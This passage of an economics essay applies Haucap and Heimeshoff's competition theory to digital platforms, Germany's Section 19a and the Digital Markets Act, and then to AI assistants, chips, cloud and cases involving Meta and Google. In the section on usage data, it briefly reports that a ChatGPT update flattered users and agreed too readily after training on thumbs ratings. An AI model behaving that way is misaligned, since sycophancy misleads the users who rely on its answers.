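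The ban would sometimes hit harmless or useful practices. Haucap and colleagues accepted this because the two possible mistakes differ in how long they last. A market that has tipped is very hard to reopen, whereas the state can lift a mistaken ban. Suppose that either mistake costs users the same amount per year, that a wrongly tolerated monopoly lasts $T_m$ years and that a mistaken ban lasts $T_b$ years. If $p$ is the probability that the practice would lead to a harmful monopoly, banning it is the better choice when

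$$p > \frac{T_b}{T_b+T_m}$$

If the monopoly would last 20 years and the ban three, a probability of 13% is enough. If the monopoly would also last only three years, the probability must exceed 50%.

The consultancy Oxera was less sure that mistaken bans do little harm. Its *Dealing with digital dominance* (2019) lists flat rates, exclusivity requirements and long cancellation periods among the practices that could fall under the rule. Some of these help customers. Amazon's Prime membership, for example, makes each purchase cheaper, but it also gives people less reason to shop elsewhere. A small platform may need the same methods to build a loyal user base. The harm may be large and hard to see if fear of the rule makes firms compete less vigorously in markets that were never going to tip.

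The formula also assumes that the state will notice and correct its mistake. A legislature has to find time to repeal a law, and meanwhile nobody can observe the products firms decided not to offer. Oxera's objection is strongest against a vague rule, and Oxera asked the authorities to give firms guidance in advance.

### The German reform and the Digital Markets Act

Germany adopted a version of the proposal in January 2021. Under Section 20(3a) of its competition act, a platform with superior market power may not hinder competitors from achieving their own network effects if this puts fair competition at serious risk. The wording is broader than the study's because it doesn't mention multi-homing, but also narrower because it leaves out platforms that share a market with a few others of similar size.

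The same reform introduced Section 19a, which went much further. It comes close to ex ante regulation, meaning rules that bind named firms in advance, without proof of an abuse in each case. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, first designates a firm as being of "paramount significance for competition across markets" for five years. It may then prohibit that firm from engaging in any of seven kinds of conduct, such as favouring its own services or making it hard for users to take their data elsewhere. In *Digital Platforms and the New 19a Tool in the German Competition Act*, Franck and Peitz (2021) stress two further departures from ordinary law, which are that the firm must prove its conduct is justified and that it can appeal only once, to the Federal Court of Justice. The Bundeskartellamt has since designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon, Apple and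 Microsoft.

The Monopolies Commission (Monopolkommission) told parliament that Section 19a in this form did not come from the expert reports prepared for the reform, which included the 2018 study. The study had raised the problem of firms with power across several markets but left many questions about it open.

Haucap and Schweitzer called the change revolutionary and expected it to make control of the platforms more effective. They compared it with ordinary abuse cases and with the draft of the Digital Markets Act by the number of steps each takes:

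| Law | What the authority has to do | Can the firm justify its conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abuse control | Define the market, show dominance, show abuse, choose a remedy | Yes |
| Section 19a | Name the firm, then forbid particular conduct | Yes, but it has to prove its case |
| Digital Markets Act (draft) | Name the firm as a "gatekeeper", after which all duties apply | No, apart from narrow exemptions |

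The European Commission had taken seven years to pursue the Google Shopping case through the ordinary route, a very long time in such a market. But Haucap and Schweitzer thought the draft act gave up too much for speed. It imposed the same rules on every gatekeeper, though Amazon earns its money from sales and commissions while Google and Facebook earn theirs mainly from advertising. They also thought it might cover too many firms.

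Their main objection was that some of the forbidden conduct can help competition. When a platform builds another service into its own, it usually weakens competition among the firms on that platform, but it may compete more strongly with other platforms. An automatic ban prevents anyone from weighing one effect against the other.

They proposed a compromise in which the Commission and each gatekeeper would have a fixed period to work out how the duties applied to that firm. If the two sides failed to agree in time, the standard rules would take effect, which would give the gatekeeper good reason to cooperate.

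In the panel report, Cabral and colleagues were more favorable to the act. They were "in broad agreement" with its vision and considered the ordinary procedure too slow for digital markets. They accepted that size thresholds should decide which firms count as gatekeepers. Like Haucap and Schweitzer, they wanted firms to have more room to justify their conduct. Alongside a "black list" of conduct that is almost always forbidden, they suggested a "grey list" of conduct, including product bundling, that a gatekeeper could try to prove helps competition.

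The final act has no general defence of this kind. It lets the Commission specify what a duty means for a particular firm, as the Commission set out to do for Google's search data, but the duties apply in the meantime.

### How far Haucap changed his mind

Haucap's theory of platforms hardly changed. His 2019 article repeats, often word for word, the five forces and the argument that a single platform can be efficient. But he later added that multi-homing preserves the network effects, so a ban on obstructing it would not sacrifice any of the efficiency that had made Haucap and Heimeshoff wary of intervening in 2013.

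Haucap kept the same theory but changed his estimate of how long monopolies last. If one leader soon replaces another, which the 2013 paper described as usual, $T_m$ is short and an authority does better to wait. By 2019 he considered the damage from tipping "almost irreversible", which makes $T_m$ long and early action worthwhile. The words "so far" had allowed for this change, and the 2018 proposal stayed within competition law.

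Haucap's support for the Digital Markets Act in 2021 is closer to a reversal. In 2013 he thought general competition law was enough, but now he backed separate duties for named firms, even if he disliked parts of the draft. Much of his case now rested on the slowness of ordinary proceedings, an argument missing from the 2013 paper. Heimeshoff didn't co-write the 2018 study or either of the 2021 papers, so the change is on record only for Haucap.

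## The five forces applied to AI assistants and models

The 2013 paper does not discuss AI, and the conclusions that its five forces suggest for AI are not Haucap and Heimeshoff's. None of the titles in Haucap's long list of publications is about competition among AI companies. The closest is a 2021 chapter on how algorithms might affect economic welfare, in a German book on regulating algorithms and AI.

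AI comes up more often on the podcast that Haucap presents with Rupprecht Podszun, a competition lawyer in Düsseldorf. According to the episode list published with Bei Anruf Wettbewerb's *Benzinpreise außer Kontrolle* (2026), they discussed the EU's new case about Meta's AI in WhatsApp on 12 December 2025. On 30 January 2026 they talked about a German government commission on competition and AI that Podszun co-chaired, and on 10 March about digital agents that produce collusive prices. The list gives the topics but not Haucap's opinions. (Collusion is a different problem from concentration. WEKO, the Swiss competition authority, gives each its own section in its 2025 report.)

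AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are also the most likely candidates so far to displace Google as Google displaced AltaVista. Goehsl (2026), in *What if disruption really happens*, points out that Google searches from Apple's Safari browser fell for the first time in April 2025, probably because people were turning to AI. Google replied at the time that its total number of searches was still growing, including on Apple devices. If assistants do replace search, the 2013 question of whether the internet drives competition or monopoly will return, since the new leader might be as hard to dislodge as Google was.

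### Network effects

A plain chatbot has almost no network effects. Someone who asks ChatGPT to correct a letter gains nothing from its other users, whereas a Skype user needed people to call.

This changes once other businesses connect to the assistant. In autumn 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside software makers and online shops, and in early 2026 it began testing advertisements. Shops want an assistant with many users, and shoppers want one that can order from many shops, so the assistant starts to resemble eBay.

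The largest assistant gains little from this if shops can serve several assistants cheaply, and so far they can. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it four months later. A hotel chain can write one connector and offer its rooms through both companies' assistants. Buyers then have no reason to gather on one assistant, as in the earlier example where every seller is on both platforms.

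Network effects are stronger for chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its own software, CUDA, which Küsters and Kullas (2026) describe as a private standard in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study for the German think tank cep. Developers write for CUDA because most AI computers contain Nvidia chips, and buyers choose Nvidia because those programs run on its chips. A competitor with an equally good chip would still have to persuade developers to rework their programs.

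### Scale and computing capacity

The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it, and neither does much of the cost of training material. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a copyright suit. The total comes to $15 per customer for a firm with 100 million customers and $1,500 per customer for a firm with one million. The suit concerned pirated copies, so the settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence. OpenAI's contract with the publisher News Corp is reportedly worth over $250 million across five years.

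High fixed costs limit the number of firms, though not necessarily to one. Suppose customers pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to answer their questions, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year to keep up with the best models (both figures are invented). The market then has room for five developers. A larger market may not have room for more. If the $100 billion doubles and the leading firms double their spending on training to outdo each other, there is still room for only five. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in 1991 for industries that compete through spending on quality or advertising.

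Some newcomers have found cheaper methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek refined its R1 model mainly with 600,000 machine-made examples of reasoning. Money has also been easy to find, since AI start-ups raised $192.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures that Küsters and Kullas cite.

AI assistants differ most clearly from the platforms of 2013 in their capacity limits. By 2019 Haucap thought such limits hardly mattered online, but every answer from an AI model uses scarce computing power. In March 2025 OpenAI restricted image requests because its chips couldn't meet demand, and that summer Anthropic set weekly limits for heavy users of its coding tool. A customer who hits such a limit can go to a competitor.

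The five-force list treats capacity limits only as something that reduces concentration. This is right for nightclubs, because one club's limited space doesn't reduce another's. But AI companies all need the same chips and electricity, so the shortage that stops one assistant from serving everybody can also keep newcomers small. Küsters and Kullas call computing power the industry's most significant bottleneck, and they think only the largest and richest firms can reliably get enough power and grid connections.

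### Differentiation

In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas thought one firm might take most of the market for models. By January 2026, they found the market "notably more competitive" than they had expected, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strong.

The three have different strengths. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, OpenAI has the most popular standalone assistant, and Google can build its models into search, phones and office software. These differences may not last because, unlike a dating site for academics, each company is also trying to be good at what its rivals do.

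Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, increase price competition. Any firm with suitable computers can offer the same model, so its price stays close to the cost of running it. The best open-weight models, now mostly Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models, so a company with a closed model can charge much more only for work where that lead matters. But open weights don't ease the chip shortage, since a downloaded model also needs computing power.

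### Multi-homing and switching

Businesses often use several models. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% used five or more, up from 29% a year earlier. A program that sends text to one model can usually send it to another with small changes. But few firms leave a supplier altogether. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that 11% of the developers it surveyed had changed supplier within a year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

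Consumers can try a second assistant for free, but few pay for two. According to Andreessen Horowitz, about 9% of consumers paid for more than one major AI service in late 2025. The contrast fits the 2013 paper's point about pricing, since developers typically pay per use and consumers pay a flat monthly fee.

Assistants also store their users' conversations and personal context, but users have ways to take these to another provider. ChatGPT has let users download their conversations since 2023, and in early 2026 Anthropic and Google both offered ways to import memories from other assistants. Küsters and Kullas therefore overstate the problem when they fear that people will be locked in because they can't move this information. It is easier to move than an eBay seller's reputation, which buyers elsewhere would have to trust, because the next assistant only has to be able to read it.

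Küsters and Kullas mention a possible duty on dominant AI companies to provide complete, machine-readable exports. It would resemble the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change network, which Haucap and colleagues wrote about in two articles, published in 2004 and 2006. But an assistant's memory isn't standardized the way a phone number is, so the new assistant may use the old one's notes badly.

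Agents, which act through a user's own accounts, may reduce multi-homing more than memory does. Users can easily ask two chatbots the same question, but they don't want two agents to book the same flight. They also have to give each new agent access to their email, calendar and payment details. People who use agents will probably settle on one for most tasks.

Defaults could then matter as much as they do in search, where many people never considered an alternative. Google can put Gemini on Android phones, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to base its new version of Siri on Google's models. Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive distribution contracts also covers the Gemini app, but a firm can benefit from being the default without an exclusive contract.

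### Do usage data improve the models?

More users can mean better search results, as Bruegel's *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search* also argues. A click is useful evidence because someone who skips two links and opens the third has shown which one looked best.

A conversation is harder to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. More data of this kind can make a model more pleasing without making it more accurate.

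Usage data work better where the user's reaction is a good test of quality. The coding tool Cursor suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025 its maker reported that a version trained on these reactions made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This looks like the feedback loop in search, but it applies to one narrow task.

The loop seems weaker for general models. DeepSeek came close to the leading American models in January 2025, before it had many users. Küsters and Kullas also expect training to rely more on carefully built tasks, in which the model practises and a program or an expert marks the result. A developer can buy or build such tasks without any customers, whereas a search engine can't buy a history of rare queries in the same way.

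Search data still matter to assistants indirectly, because an assistant that looks up current facts needs a good search engine. The European Commission's proceedings on Google's search data therefore also cover whether chatbot providers may obtain the data. In a separate case opened in December 2025, the Commission is examining Google's use of web publishers' pages and YouTube videos for its own AI. YouTube's rules forbid competing developers from training on the videos.

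### Market shares at each level

A single market share for "AI" would hide large differences between the levels of the industry. The table uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. The figures for assistants come from the web-traffic company Similarweb, and those for paid model access come from Menlo Ventures. The other two rows use figures from Küsters and Kullas.

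| Level | Shares | Index, counting only these firms |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants (website visits, January 2026) | ChatGPT 64.5%, Gemini 21.5% | 4,600 |
| Paid model access (business spending, 2025) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800 |
| Cloud computing (second quarter of 2025) | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,500 |
| AI chips (2025) | Nvidia 80–90% | 6,400–8,100 |

Küsters and Kullas give Nvidia a share of up to 92%, but the source they cite for this number is about "AIB" graphics cards, which are add-in boards for personal computers and unrelated to AI. Their other source, which puts Nvidia's share of chips for AI training at 80–90%, is better. The remaining rows also have weaknesses. Website visits leave out phone apps and assistants inside other products, Menlo has a stake in the firm it ranks first, and the cloud figures include computing unrelated to AI.

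ChatGPT's share of visits had been about 87% a year earlier. In a tipping market the leader's share should grow, but ChatGPT's fell. Most of the lost share went to Gemini, whose owner, Google, already had billions of users. The fall is good evidence against a ChatGPT monopoly but weaker evidence that an unknown newcomer could take share from the leader.

The levels are also connected. Google makes chips, rents out computing power, trains models and controls Android. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Three or four strong model developers offer less protection against market power if each depends on one of a few cloud companies that also sell competing AI services.

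### WhatsApp and Android

Two European cases test what happens when the owner of a popular service controls how people reach competing assistants.

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT and other assistants in WhatsApp like any other contact. OpenAI counted more than 50 million users there. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose assistants starting 15 January, while its own Meta AI remained available. The European Commission opened a case on 4 December. Later that month, Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating, ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy.

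Meta argued that chatbots strained a system built for businesses to talk to their customers, and that people could find assistants in app stores and elsewhere. The second point is the multi-homing argument from 2013. It is partly right, since anyone can install the ChatGPT app, but the search experiments showed that few people look for an alternative when one service is already in front of them. A small, little-known assistant would lose the most.

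In February 2026 the Commission said it intended to order Meta to give competitors access while the investigation continued. In March Meta announced that it would readmit them in Europe for 12 months, for a fee of roughly 5 to 13 cents per message. At those prices a conversation with 20 replies costs the provider between 1 and 2.65 euros, which is hard to recover from someone who uses the assistant for free.

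This kind of obstruction is close to what Haucap and his co-authors wanted to ban in 2018. Haucap returned to the subject in a 2020 chapter with Benjamin Schröder on limits to multi-homing, using the ticket seller CTS Eventim and two Google advertising services as examples. The Commission doesn't need a new rule to act against Meta, because it regards Meta as probably dominant in messaging and can therefore apply the ordinary ban on abuse. It proposed an interim order only about two months after opening the case, whereas Google Shopping took seven years to reach a decision.

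The Android proceedings rest on the Digital Markets Act, which already binds Google. On 27 January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give other AI companies the same access to Android's functions as Gemini has. An assistant that can respond to a spoken command or operate other apps is much more useful than one the user must first open. Google objected that more rules could endanger privacy and security. The objection has some merit, because an assistant that can read the screen can also read bank details, but it applies to Gemini too.

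### Should the Digital Markets Act cover AI?

The act applies to a fixed list of "core platform services", which includes search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not name AI models or chatbots. In its final report of April 2026, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, 2026), the German commission that Podszun co-chaired recommended treating AI applications as core platform services. It also wanted the EU to designate cloud companies as gatekeepers on qualitative grounds and to adapt the act's duties to AI and cloud computing.

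The duties would need some adapting. A ban on ranking one's own services first makes sense for a page of ten links, but an assistant may give only one answer. Haucap and Schweitzer objected in 2021 that the act imposed the same rules on very different businesses. Adding AI assistants would make the businesses it covers even more varied.

The size thresholds raise another difficulty. The act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone in the six months to September 2025. But a chatbot that only answers questions has hardly any business users in the act's sense. It gains them when shops and software makers connect to it, which is also when its network effects begin, so the business-user threshold may fit the economics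 of chatbots better than it seems to.

Küsters and Kullas doubt that investigations lasting three to five years can keep up with an industry in which the competitive position may reverse several times in that period. They propose partly automated monthly market assessments by the Commission's competition department and faster reviews of major AI partnerships. But if leads in AI are that short, a fixed list of gatekeepers may also go out of date. The 2013 argument for waiting would then be stronger for models, though not for chips, where Küsters and Kullas found that Nvidia's lead had grown since 2024.

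The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz also wants closer control of minority stakes, AI partnerships and "acqui-hires", in which a large firm hires a start-up's team instead of buying the company. Microsoft did this with the AI company Inflection in 2024. The Bundeskartellamt concluded that the deal counted as a merger but fell outside its jurisdiction because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

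Two of the commission's members run companies that could gain from stricter rules for the American leaders. Rolf Schumann, another co-chair, runs Schwarz Digits, which competes with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services, and Richard Socher heads the AI search company you.com. The same commission asked for simpler rules on data protection and under the EU's AI Act, which cost the members' own industry money.
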